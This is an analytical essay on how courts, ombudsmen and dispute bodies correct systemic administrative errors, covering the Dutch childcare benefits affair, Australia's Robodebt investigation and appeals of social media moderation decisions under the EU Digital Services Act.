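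In October 2019 the court abandoned its view that the law left it no choice. It did so in two rulings issued on the same day, although parliament had changed neither act. In the first, it held that the Childcare Act allowed Toeslagen to grant a partial allowance for partial payment. In the second, a mother of five faced a demand for €34,566. The advances had gone to the childminding agency's bank account, hardly any care had taken place, and a criminal court had convicted two people over false applications that included hers. The court now read Article 26 as requiring the parent to pay what Toeslagen reclaims, while allowing Toeslagen to reclaim less than the full amount. It held that reclaiming the full sum from a victim of the fraud was disproportionate.

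Most scholars who have since written about the old reading think it was wrong, though more of them defend it for Article 26 than for the Childcare Act. The court accepts that it could and should have abandoned that reading earlier, and has apologised to the parents it failed to protect.

### What outsiders concluded

A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the court should have set the statute aside by applying general principles of good administration. That would have gone further than the court did in 2019, when it kept the statute but interpreted it differently.

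The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published its opinion in October 2021. It considered the failures serious and systemic and found that all branches of government had contributed to them. Much of its advice concerns the flow of information. According to the Raad van State review's summary of the opinion, an ombudsman may hear of a systemic problem long before the highest court does, because complaining is simpler and cheaper than litigating. The Commission recommended a channel, perhaps an annual report or regular meetings, through which judges could alert parliament and government to laws that cause systemic problems. This would help where judges recognise a problem but think they cannot solve it. It would have done less to change the Council of State's reading of the law, since Rotterdam's letter had already reached the right people.

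A parliamentary inquiry was harsher in its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). The inquiry applied that description to parliament, government and the courts.

### Changes to the law and the court

The October 2019 rulings left Toeslagen to decide what to do about parents who had already lost their cases, and the government set up a compensation operation. For current claims, the finance ministry adopted a policy of proportional allowances. Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) annotated a February 2020 ruling in which Toeslagen had recalculated a parent's 2014 allowance on this basis. There were still problems with the file. Toeslagen said it had sent notices about money it had set off against the allowance, but it produced a computer printout instead of copies.

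In 2020, Parliament wrote proportionality into the general benefits act, along with a hardship clause and a specific hardship scheme for childcare allowances. The number of childcare disputes fell sharply, and the Council of State ruled on only three that year.

The amendments did not cover every strict provision. Drahmann and Jongkind (2021) discuss a ruling on another part of the Childcare Act that gives officials no discretion, and conclude that judges would not test it for proportionality unless parliament told them to. Parliament had passed a motion calling for such a test. In 2024 the government consulted on a broader bill to amend the General Administrative Law Act, which would allow more room for proportionate decisions and make mistakes easier to correct.

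The court has also changed its own methods. In 2021 it appointed two more advocates-general, who give independent legal opinions before it rules, and since July of that year it has been able to invite outsiders to comment on the likely effects of a ruling. In February 2022 it adopted a stricter proportionality test, under which it can consider whether a measure is suitable and necessary as well as whether its burden on the individual is fair.

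The review also proposed that the court re-examine strict lines of case law periodically, register settlements and assign someone to argue against the prevailing view in difficult cases. Re-examination at fixed intervals addresses the childcare failure most directly, because it does not depend on a judge being willing to object. But the court reconsidered the rule in 2014 and 2016 and kept it. The same judges could do so again unless they also have to answer, in a published ruling, the arguments of lower courts that disagree.

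Article 120 of the Dutch constitution still bars courts from testing acts of parliament against the constitution. The Venice Commission suggested that the government consider amending it or introducing another form of constitutional review, but an amendment has to pass parliament twice, with an election in between. Constitutional review could help with a statute that really leaves no choice. Even without it, the court in the childcare cases could have protected parents who had paid most of their costs.

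## Ombudsmen who investigate a whole system

An ombudsman can examine a faulty rule without waiting for an appeal that challenges it. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, and the Dutch National Ombudsman investigated part of the childcare benefits affair. The Dutch office reached the right conclusion about 232 families, but the government treated their case as an isolated one. The Australian office never settled whether the debts were lawful. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the royal commission's verdict that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good".

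### From complaints to recommendations

An own-motion investigation usually starts when many people complain about the same thing. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) counted 241 complaints about debts raised under Robodebt between November 2016 and January 2017. Total contacts about Centrelink rose 87%, from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. The department had sent debt notices to about 126,600 people under the new system in 2016, so there was roughly one complaint for every 500 people. That would be a very low take-up rate for an appeal body, but an ombudsman needs only enough complaints to see a pattern.

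The office then tells the agency that it is investigating and decides what to examine. It asks for documents and data, questions officials and may place its own staff in the agency's building. Before publishing, it shows the agency an outline or draft. It may return later to check whether the agency has carried out the recommendations.

An ombudsman has more freedom than a tribunal to choose which questions to examine. When Terry Carney heard a Robodebt appeal as a tribunal member in March 2017, he had to decide whether averaged income could prove a debt before he could decide whether the applicant owed money. An ombudsman can investigate confusing letters, unanswered phones and poor staff training, which an appeal would hardly touch, but can also leave out the most important question.

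### The 2017 Robodebt investigation

Richard Glenn was acting Ombudsman from January to April 2017. His staff met officials on 16 January to discuss the scope of the investigation. One official wrote in an email afterwards that the investigators were comfortable with the policy and would concentrate on how the department had implemented it. The email appears in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people whom the royal commission had referred for investigation.

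Within that scope, Glenn's criticism was detailed and mostly right. The first letters left out the phone number of the team that handled the debts. Many people did not realise that the program would average their income unless they entered a figure for each fortnight. People had to find pay records sometimes six or seven years old, although the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Glenn called the department's demand unfair to people who had to find old evidence or could not get it.

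He illustrated the problems with complaints that his office had investigated. In these five, staff reassessed the debt after the person challenged it.

| Person | First debt | Debt after reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms D | A$2,203 | A$332 |
| Mr S | A$3,777 | A$0 |
| Ms H | A$5,875 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914 | A$610 |
| Ms B | A$1,442 | A$268 |
| Total | A$16,211 | A$1,210 |

Ms H had stopped working for one employer in November 2010 and told Centrelink this when she claimed benefit, but the employer's tax return covered the whole year. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. When she asked Centrelink to contact the employer, staff told her this was her responsibility.

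The five debts fell by 93% in total. People whose debts were wrong were the most likely to complain, so this figure can't be applied to the average debt. Yet Glenn also said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services) at the time of the decision. Almost any debt would meet that standard. Daniel, in the earlier example, owed nothing, but his A$5,720 debt would count as accurate because the department had only his yearly total.

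Glenn was also reassured by a comparison with the old manual process. About 20% of the people the department contacted could explain the discrepancy and ended up with no debt, much the same share as before. But officers had previously pursued only the riskiest of some 300,000 discrepancies a year, while the new system was meant to pursue them all. Checking less suspicious files should have produced a higher share of false alarms, so the unchanged share was a sign that the program might be turning some of them into debts.

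Glenn asked whether the department had modelled how many debts would be too high or too low, and learned that it had not. As a first step towards a better test, he suggested that it recheck a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied. This could have shown how often averaging gave the wrong amount. It would not have settled whether the department could lawfully use an average to raise a debt at all, and Glenn's report did not resolve that either.

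### Edits, missing advice and a false explanation

The investigators sent the Department of Human Services an outline of their report on 30 January. One official told colleagues that this was a chance to "effectively co-write" the report, since the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another wanted to take out the problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He disliked even the words "improve" and "clarify", because they suggested something was wrong with the system.

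Jason McNamara, a senior official, agreed at the royal commission that one edit had made a sentence less scathing. He called such suggestions normal and pointed out that the Ombudsman could reject them. According to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022), he later boasted in a job application that he had "shaped" the report. Part of his defence is sound, because agencies should have a chance to correct factual errors, but the Ombudsman's office was responsible for deciding how serious the faults were.

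The more serious deception concerned legal advice. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had known since December 2014 that its own lawyers thought averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In January 2017, during the investigation, it asked them the narrower question of whether the government could use an average as a last resort, when it had no other information. The lawyer who answered recalled being told that the department needed a legal basis for the practice. She said yes, but only in general terms and without details of the information being used.

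On 19 February the Ombudsman's staff asked the department for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. The lawyer found the 2014 advice and told colleagues that the request covered it, and her manager agreed. Four days later Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, approved a reply that included only the 2017 advice. The investigators noticed the gap because an old ministerial briefing from the other department mentioned advice that the scheme would need a change in the law, and they asked for that advice the next day.

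The department sent the 2014 advice on 1 March, with an explanation claiming that the scheme had been adjusted after the early legal concerns and no longer needed new legislation. In a draft the previous evening, officials had admitted that nobody was sure whether the scheme had changed or the department had originally misunderstood it, but they left this doubt out of the version they sent. The royal commission found that the claimed adjustment was false and that Wilson knew it was.

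In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her for prosecution, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions from the investigation and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The royal commission had also found that Catherine Halbert, a manager, misled the office, but the Commission cleared her. She had become responsible for the scheme only about three weeks before Christmas. She testified that when she asked a colleague how it had got through the budget process, he said he could not remember. A department can evidently give an ombudsman a false history even when some of the people preparing it do not know what really happened, so the investigators needed the original records as well as the department's account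 of them.

### The legal question that nobody referred

The deception only partly explains the missing finding. The Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice for 40 days before it published its report on 10 April. Its staff still doubted what the department had told them, and a draft of the report raised questions about legality, according to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt* (2023). The final version left those questions out.

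Glenn could have referred the legal question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for an opinion rather than decide it himself, or recommended that the head of the department refer it. He did neither, and admitted at the royal commission that he should have made the referral. The commission thought he should have published the draft passage on legality even without a referral.

In his defence, he was in the post for about four months, two departments were obstructing his office, and the only recent advice available to him supported averaging. The policy department sent that advice on the condition that the office not mention it in any report, but he was still free to seek the tribunal's opinion. Carney had already rejected averaging on 8 March, but his decision was not public.

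Readers could easily mistake the report for clearance of the scheme. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission says Glenn determined that the scheme complied with legislation and policy, but the royal commission criticised him for not commenting and for being unclear. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, cited the report when a Senate committee criticised the scheme. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about four-fifths of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after early 2017.

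### Checking the recommendations in 2019

Glenn made eight recommendations, and the departments agreed to all of them. His successor's office began checking the departments' progress in September 2017. *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019) reported that the departments had implemented most of the recommendations. The share of debts that carried the 10% recovery fee had fallen from about 71% to 37%.

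One recommendation was that the department reconsider fees it had already charged. It sent 114,653 letters telling people they could ask for a review. Only 4,857 people got in touch, and 707, about 0.6% of those who received a letter, requested a review. Manthorpe counted the recommendation as met, although he would have preferred letters that explained the fee better. The outcome was poor in practice. The department knew which debts included the fee and could have reconsidered them without waiting to be asked.

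Manthorpe was also encouraged that the department now reduced or cancelled about 8% of debts after people contacted it, down from 16%. This figure resembles an overturn rate and has the same weakness. Better letters and more phone calls may well have prevented some false debts, but they could not make the other debts lawful.

The department had still not met one of Glenn's recommendations, which was that its letters explain that averaging could make a debt less accurate, especially for people with irregular pay. Until September 2018 the letters mentioned only that the department might apply tax office data. Manthorpe made four more recommendations, again about clearer information. None of the original eight concerned the legality of averaging, so someone checking only those eight could find good progress on a scheme that a court would reject seven months later.

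The ombudsman's office returned to the issue of averaging itself only after the government changed the scheme in November 2019. barnoldlaw (2021) quotes the office's account of the further own-motion investigation it opened because of that change.

### The 232 Dutch families

In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman found that Toeslagen, the benefits agency, had treated about 232 families in the Eindhoven investigation disproportionately. It had stopped their allowances and then left many of them waiting a long time for a decision. He recommended that the agency apologise to the families and compensate them.

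The Ombudsman's findings covered all the families, including those who had never gone to court. This was a clear advantage over an appeal, since the Council of State's ruling five months earlier had been for one parent from the same group. But his investigation concerned only parents who had used one childminding agency, so the government could treat what he found as a problem with one fraud investigation.

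In 2020 an advisory committee chaired by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, concluded that Toeslagen had treated other groups of parents in the same way. The "all or nothing" rule had remained in force for more than two years after the Ombudsman's report.

Glenn's Australian report examined a scheme that affected hundreds of thousands of people but left out the legal question. The Dutch Ombudsman condemned what had happened to a small group, but someone had to check the fraud team's other investigations to learn whether that group was typical. An ombudsman who finds misconduct towards one group can recommend such a check and ask the agency to publish the results by a fixed date.

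### Getting the documents

Glenn's office relied on informal requests, which the departments could answer incompletely without breaking the Ombudsman Act. It could have issued formal notices instead, with penalties for refusing to comply. In February 2017, the policy department's lawyer told colleagues that the request was informal and that a formal notice would leave very few grounds for withholding anything. The royal commission thought the office had assumed that public servants would act in good faith.

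The royal commission recommended a legal duty on departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman (recommendation 21.1), and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to search their records (recommendation 21.2). Parliament enacted both in February 2025, in the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*. The duty is broader than the commission proposed because it also applies to preliminary inquiries and follow-up work on recommendations.

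The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* explains that investigators can now search electronic records remotely. Failing to give them reasonable help is an offence. An agency can refuse remote access if it would endanger a system's security, but investigators can then inspect the records on site. The government expected agencies to give access only to relevant material, but Iain Anderson, the current Ombudsman, insisted that his office must decide what is relevant. He is right, because officials withheld the 2014 advice partly by reading the request too narrowly.

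These powers would have helped in 2017. The investigators eventually obtained the 2014 advice without them, but with a search they might also have found the instructions behind it and the draft containing an admission of doubt about the scheme's history. Those records would have made the department's explanation much harder to believe.

Recommendation 21.3 would have put agencies' legal divisions in charge of their responses to own-motion investigations. The government accepted it only in principle, because some agencies have no legal division and in others the investigation might concern the lawyers' own work. It preferred a rule that nobody directly involved in the matter could lead the response. Robodebt supports both positions. The lawyers correctly advised releasing the 2014 advice, and officials outside the legal branch decided not to. But one of those lawyers had written the doubtful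 advice of January 2017.

### Choosing the question

An ombudsman with better access to documents may still fail to ask the right question. Recommendation 21.5 was to preserve the Ombudsman's power to refer legal questions when a new tribunal replaced the old one. The government agreed and promised the necessary amendments. The power is useful, but Glenn had it in 2017 and did not use it.

A stronger remedy would be to require every own-motion report on an automated system to state whether the investigators had examined the legality of its method and what they had concluded. If serious doubt remained, the Ombudsman would have to refer the question or explain publicly why not. Readers of such a report on Robodebt would have learned that the legal question was open, and the report would have been a much weaker defence for Tudge.

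Legal questions take time to resolve, so a referral under such a rule could delay advice that would help people immediately. In 2017 the office could have avoided most of that delay by publishing its findings about letters and phone lines in April while the tribunal considered averaging.

Recommendation 21.4 was that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the agency, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says investigators must now do so. The log will help a later inquiry trace who proposed which changes to the report. The office would protect readers sooner by publishing the agency's main objections with the report, along with the passages it changed in response.

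The most damaging weakness in the Robodebt investigation was the choice of question. The investigators already had conflicting legal advice, and the departments accepted every recommendation they made. Yet the 2025 reforms mainly target agencies that hide information. They do much less about an ombudsman who has the information but avoids the issue.

### When an agency can say no

None of the five recommendations makes an ombudsman's findings binding. Civil Liberties Australia, an advocacy group, called the 2025 changes piecemeal and objected that the Ombudsman still could not decide complaints. Matthew Groves, a law professor, thought the criticism unfair because the changes were part of a wider reform that also replaced the tribunal and restored the Administrative Review Council.

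Robodebt is a poor argument for binding recommendations. The departments agreed to all of Glenn's recommendations, so making them compulsory would have changed little. The income apportionment affair is a better argument, because the department corrected past decisions only for people who asked.

Giving an ombudsman the power to issue orders would also make its quick, informal inquiries more like court cases, because agencies would want hearings and rights of appeal before it could impose a costly correction on them. Agencies could instead be required to accept each recommendation or publish their reasons for refusing within a fixed period. If the disagreement was about the law, the Ombudsman could then refer it to the tribunal. This would not guarantee a correction either, but an agency could no longer ignore a finding it disliked.

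### The jobseeker payment cancellations

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 reports on automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments are an early indication of whether the office has changed. From April 2022, the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment for certain breaches of the rules on looking for work, but the automated process continued without that step. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

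This time the office compared the program with the statute and published its answer, whereas in 2017 it had concentrated on whether people understood their letters. It had also said plainly in 2023 that income apportionment was unlawful, so its practice had begun to change before Parliament gave it new powers.

But this was an easier case than Robodebt. The responsible department had already paused the cancellations about a year before the August report, so the Ombudsman was not contradicting a government that still defended its method. These reports do not show whether the office would now refer a disputed legal question to the tribunal while a scheme was still running, as Glenn could have done.

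## Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people contest a social media platform's decision, first with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. The body's decision is not binding, so the platform can reject it, much as an agency can reject an ombudsman's recommendation. Often the platform does not send the body the disputed post, so the body finds for the user without having seen it.

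### The route of one removed photograph

In December 2025 a photographer from Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. Both nipples were blurred, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. The case appears in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026. The Appeals Centre, based in Dublin, is one of the outside bodies the Act created.

Article 17 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the platform to send the photographer a statement of reasons by the date the restriction begins. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the post supposedly broke and the ways to challenge the removal. It must also disclose any use of automation to find the post or decide what to do with it. This disclosure helps the photographer because a classifier that misclassifies one blurred picture may well misclassify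 similar ones.

Article 20 gives the photographer at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone to make them.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether platforms obey that last rule. *Rights without reach* (2025), a study by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, found that TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to process 76% of HateAid's complaints in 2024. HateAid suspects automation, but a system that releases answers at fixed intervals could produce the same pattern. The timing therefore justifies an inspection but does not prove a breach.

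Under Article 21, the photographer can choose any certified dispute body. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counted nine that national regulators had certified in eight countries. Two of the five authors work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and the other three work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

The dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in a highly complex case. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and repays the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to repay the platform's costs unless the body finds that the user clearly acted in bad faith.

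The Appeals Centre overturned the removal and recommended that Meta restore the photograph for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, but it could have refused, because dispute bodies cannot impose a settlement under Article 21. The photographer could also have gone to court at any stage to seek a binding order, but few people would sue over one photograph.

### What each stage has reversed

Platforms' own reviewers handle almost all appeals. Users contested 165 million decisions internally in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta and won 35% of the time, according to a Commission spokesperson in PPC Land's *European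 Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*.

Outside bodies review far fewer cases than the platforms do. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. If the 165 million complaints were spread evenly over time, platforms refused about 29 million every six months, or roughly 16,000 for every case reviewed by an outside body.

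Use of external review has grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, and more than 65,000 since the centre began accepting them in November 2024.

According to its previous report, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which it could take about 12,400. It made 10,285 decisions, each taking 65 days on average. In the cases where its reviewers examined the content, they overturned 1,714 platform decisions (59%) and upheld 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform does not supply the content.

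| Dispute about | Decisions | Default decisions | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform removed | About 1,800 | About 1,200 | About 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | About 3,200 | About 1,100 | About 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | About 5,200 | About 5,100 | Under 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 10,285 | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

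The first two figures for suspended accounts are the total minus the other rows, and the total also includes a few disputes about pages and groups.

### Why 59% and 30% do not compare

The Appeals Centre's 59% and the Commission's 30% cover different mixes of cases, so the gap between them doesn't show that outside reviewers are twice as good at finding mistakes. The Commission's figure covers decisions against users' own content or accounts, whereas almost three-quarters of the cases that the Appeals Centre reviewed concerned something a platform had left up. For removals and suspensions alone, the centre's overturn rate was about 49%.

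Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the 2,907 reviewed disputes, and the centre overturned 68% of the decisions they challenged. Without those cases, its overturn rate would have been about 54%.

Not all the cases went through internal review first. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* explains that users can go straight to a dispute body. The wording of Article 21 supports this, although HateAid believed that it had to complain to the platform first. People who complain internally and then continue to a dispute body are a selected group, which affects overturn rates as described earlier.

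Comparing the two stages of review on the same cases would be fairer, and HateAid came close to doing this on a small scale. Between April 2024 and July 2025, it reported 301 posts that its lawyers considered very likely to be illegal. When platforms refused to remove posts, HateAid complained through the platforms' internal systems. 24% of these complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

HateAid also took 50 cases to four dispute bodies, which had decided 25 of them by the end of the study. The bodies found the post illegal in 20 cases and closed four others because the post had already disappeared. The remaining complaint failed, apparently because it went to the Appeals Centre, which checks posts against a platform's own rules rather than the law.

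Whenever an outside body considered whether a post was legal, it agreed with HateAid. A complainant had picked these posts for being clearly illegal, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary disputes. It does suggest that the platforms' internal reviewers were missing real errors.

### Signs of rule errors

The Appeals Centre's overturn rates for individual policies are more useful than its total rate because they can point to rule errors. Under the platforms' policies on restricted goods, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, it overturned 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up. If these disputes are at all typical, platforms remove too much under their restricted goods policies and too little under their hate speech policies.

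Complaints from digiQ, a Slovak group, suggest that one cause is poor moderation in Slovak. Most concerned Slovak hate speech that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. The centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed for the group. Each of its decisions covers only one post, but a filter that works badly in Slovak will miss similar posts every day.

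The centre leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions. In March 2026, however, it sent examples from digiQ and two other groups to the European Commission and a board of national regulators for a report on systemic risks. This gives someone with wider powers a chance to see the pattern, although the report alone cannot fix a filter.

### Default decisions are not findings of error

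The Appeals Centre issues a default decision, without judging the post, when the platform fails to supply the material needed for review. Counting defaults as overturns would give an overturn rate of 88%, but nobody knows how many of the 7,378 platform decisions in the default cases were wrong. If all of them were right, the platforms erred in 17% of the decided cases.

If the defaults of each type had been decided in the same proportions as the reviewed cases of that type, the overall rate would have been about 47%. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because cases in which a platform can find the content may differ from the rest.

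Some published overturn rates combine cases where the platform was wrong with cases where it sent no content to review. *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, an October 2025 interview from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, reports such a combined rate: the Appeals Centre had overturned over three-quarters of the decisions in 1,500 disputes. The centre's November 2026 report gives a similar rate, about three-quarters, but only for cases that its staff reviewed.

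The rise from 59% to about three-quarters between the centre's last two reports may be partly due to a change in the cases. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* covers the latest report, in which the centre found that platforms left up scams that broke the platforms' own rules. The centre began accepting disputes about scams in December 2025. By March 2026 they were its largest category, and it had overturned 80% of the first 45 decisions to leave a suspected scam online. More disputes of this kind would raise the overall rate even if the platforms' moderation had not worsened.

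User Rights' figures should also be read with caution. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, but the share was 72.1% among those where it carried out a substantive legal review. In cases about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the post, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of these favoured the complainant.

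### Why the content does not arrive

The Appeals Centre has the most difficulty reviewing account suspensions. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but reviewed fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram. Posts that are still up are easier to review because the centre's staff can follow the user's link. Once a platform has removed a post or an account, the staff depend on the platform to supply the content.

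According to the centre, platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the content, even though the user has supplied every detail the platforms agreed was needed to identify it. In other cases they send only the short description from the user's profile. Some platforms have argued that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing material that may break the rules. The centre rejects this argument, and the Act supports the centre's position, because Article 20 lists decisions to suspend or terminate an account and Article 21 applies to the same decisions.

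Eder and colleagues offer a more sympathetic explanation. Some platforms keep their moderation records in separate internal systems and struggle to assemble the history of a single decision. Setting up a connection with each dispute body also takes work. RTR, the Austrian body, reported that a complicated set-up process had hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

The Appeals Centre's request for information may also be poorly suited to some suspensions. The Centre asks for the last piece of content that caused the suspension, or for other relevant information, and considers a profile description to be of little use. But most of the eligible disputes concerned accounts that platforms had banned under their account policies, where the profile can be the main evidence. In February 2026, for example, Meta disabled an Instagram account because of its name and profile picture,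 the only content it had posted.

YouTube objected on privacy grounds. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a news report on the centre's first months, a spokesperson said that the centre lacked the safeguards YouTube needed before sharing users' data. YouTube also pointed to its own appeals system. The privacy concern was reasonable because a moderation file can contain personal information about people other than the complainant. The problem proved solvable, as the two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube sent its first content.

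YouTube still maintains that the Act does not cover comments. HateAid found that the platform offered an internal complaint procedure for reported videos but not for reported comments. Articles 20 and 21 refer to information that users provide and make no exception for comments, so YouTube's position is hard to reconcile with the text.

A platform has little to lose by staying silent. The Act makes it pay the dispute body's fees when the user wins, and a user who loses does not normally have to cover them. The default decision does not bind the platform, and it contains no reasons that might embarrass the platform in public or help the user in court.

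The centre upheld 65% of the suspensions it could review, including TikTok's ban on a user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. If the cases it could not review were similar, making defaults binding would automatically reinstate about 3,300 accounts that a reviewer would have kept suspended. A higher fee for each default would put pressure on platforms without restoring accounts that nobody had examined. The Act would need to be amended first, because it caps fees at the dispute body's costs.

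### Decisions that platforms do not carry out

User Rights measures how often a platform ends up treating the content as User Rights recommended. In 2025 this "effectiveness" rate was about 90% at TikTok and 13% at Meta. The rate includes not only cases in which the platform complied with a ruling against it, but also cases it conceded at the start and cases in which User Rights agreed with it.

A second measure is how often complainants got what they wanted, either the return of their own post or the removal of someone else's. This happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. The two measures together make it unlikely that Meta's low score results only from the definition used.

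Early concessions may explain part of the gap between platforms. User Rights forwards the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider before the case proceeds. Platforms reversed themselves at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. One platform did so in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. An early reversal is the best result for the user because it doesn't depend on the platform later complying with an adverse decision.

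The Appeals Centre knows less about what happens after its decisions, because platforms do not report this consistently. It sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three hate speech groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

Some of the disputed posts are clear-cut cases. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. By the time of its report, the centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes and found against Meta in all of them, but several of the posts were still online.

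HateAid had a better experience, though with far fewer cases. Instagram and TikTok carried out every decision that User Rights made on HateAid's complaints in 2024. Across HateAid's whole study, platforms removed the post after about two-thirds of the decisions that found it illegal. Successful users sometimes had to wait. TikTok took more than two and a half months to act on one decision by the Appeals Centre.

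The Act requires platforms to deal with dispute bodies in good faith and to publish the share of outside decisions they carry out, which gives them some reason to cooperate. Those reports are not always reliable. X said it had received no cases in a period when HateAid had brought two against it. One of the two dispute bodies said it had forwarded its case to X during that period, while the other forwarded its case only months later.

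Internal appeals are easier to enforce than outside decisions because the Act requires platforms to offer them. According to *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a note by the law firm RPC, the Commission treats a robust appeals process as a core obligation in its preliminary findings, and platforms that fall short can be fined up to 6% of global revenue. A platform takes less risk by rejecting an outside decision it has considered, because the Act allows it to disagree.

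### Fees, funding and consistency

The industry association CCIA published its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) before most dispute bodies had decided a case. It warned that each country's regulator could interpret the requirement of "necessary" expertise differently. It also asked for data protection rules, guidance on reasonable fees and safeguards against abuse of the system.

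The most serious objection is financial. Users choose the dispute body and platforms pay it, so a body could attract more business by gaining a reputation for siding with users. The Act tries to prevent this by capping fees at the body's costs, banning pay that depends on the outcome and requiring independence from both sides. The Appeals Centre upheld 41% of the platform decisions it reviewed, which suggests that it does not have a policy of always siding with users, though it could still have a milder bias towards them.

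Others might instead suspect the Appeals Centre of favouring Meta. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that the centre's start-up money was a one-time grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. The centre says it is independent of Meta and is now funded by the fees it charges platforms for each case. It has repeatedly criticised Meta in public, which gives no sign that the grant has led it to favour the company.

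CCIA's worry about abuse has some basis, because a single organisation can submit hundreds of disputes at once. Platforms may refuse a dispute if another decision has already settled the same complaint about the same content. Dispute bodies also reject many cases. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 it received, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21. These rejections probably reflect confusion about the rules more than abuse.

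The dispute bodies differ most in whether they issue a decision. User Rights decided nearly all of HateAid's complaints and gave detailed reasons. RTR decided one of 14, and ADROIT, in Malta, decided none of 11, some of which had been pending for more than ten months. HateAid concluded that the outcome for users often depends on chance. It wants a code of conduct for the bodies and Commission guidelines on deadlines and on giving reasons.

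These results do not show whether two bodies would decide the same post differently. Finding out would require sending identical disputes to several bodies and comparing their decisions. The Appeals Centre says that platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission are discussing common standards during 2026, and it would be sensible to include such a test in that work.

### Meta's Oversight Board

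Meta set up a different kind of outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. Its members include academics, journalists and civil society figures, and Meta pays for it, according to Digital Journal. Under the rules in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out every case decision. The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta is free to reject.

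The Board takes few cases and chooses them for their wider importance. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes one, in which Meta disabled an account over its name and profile picture. The name contained a racial slur, and the picture showed leaders of a twentieth-century Romanian fascist movement. Two users had reported the account, and a human reviewer decided that it broke the rules. The account's owner did not appeal, but Meta referred the case to the Board.

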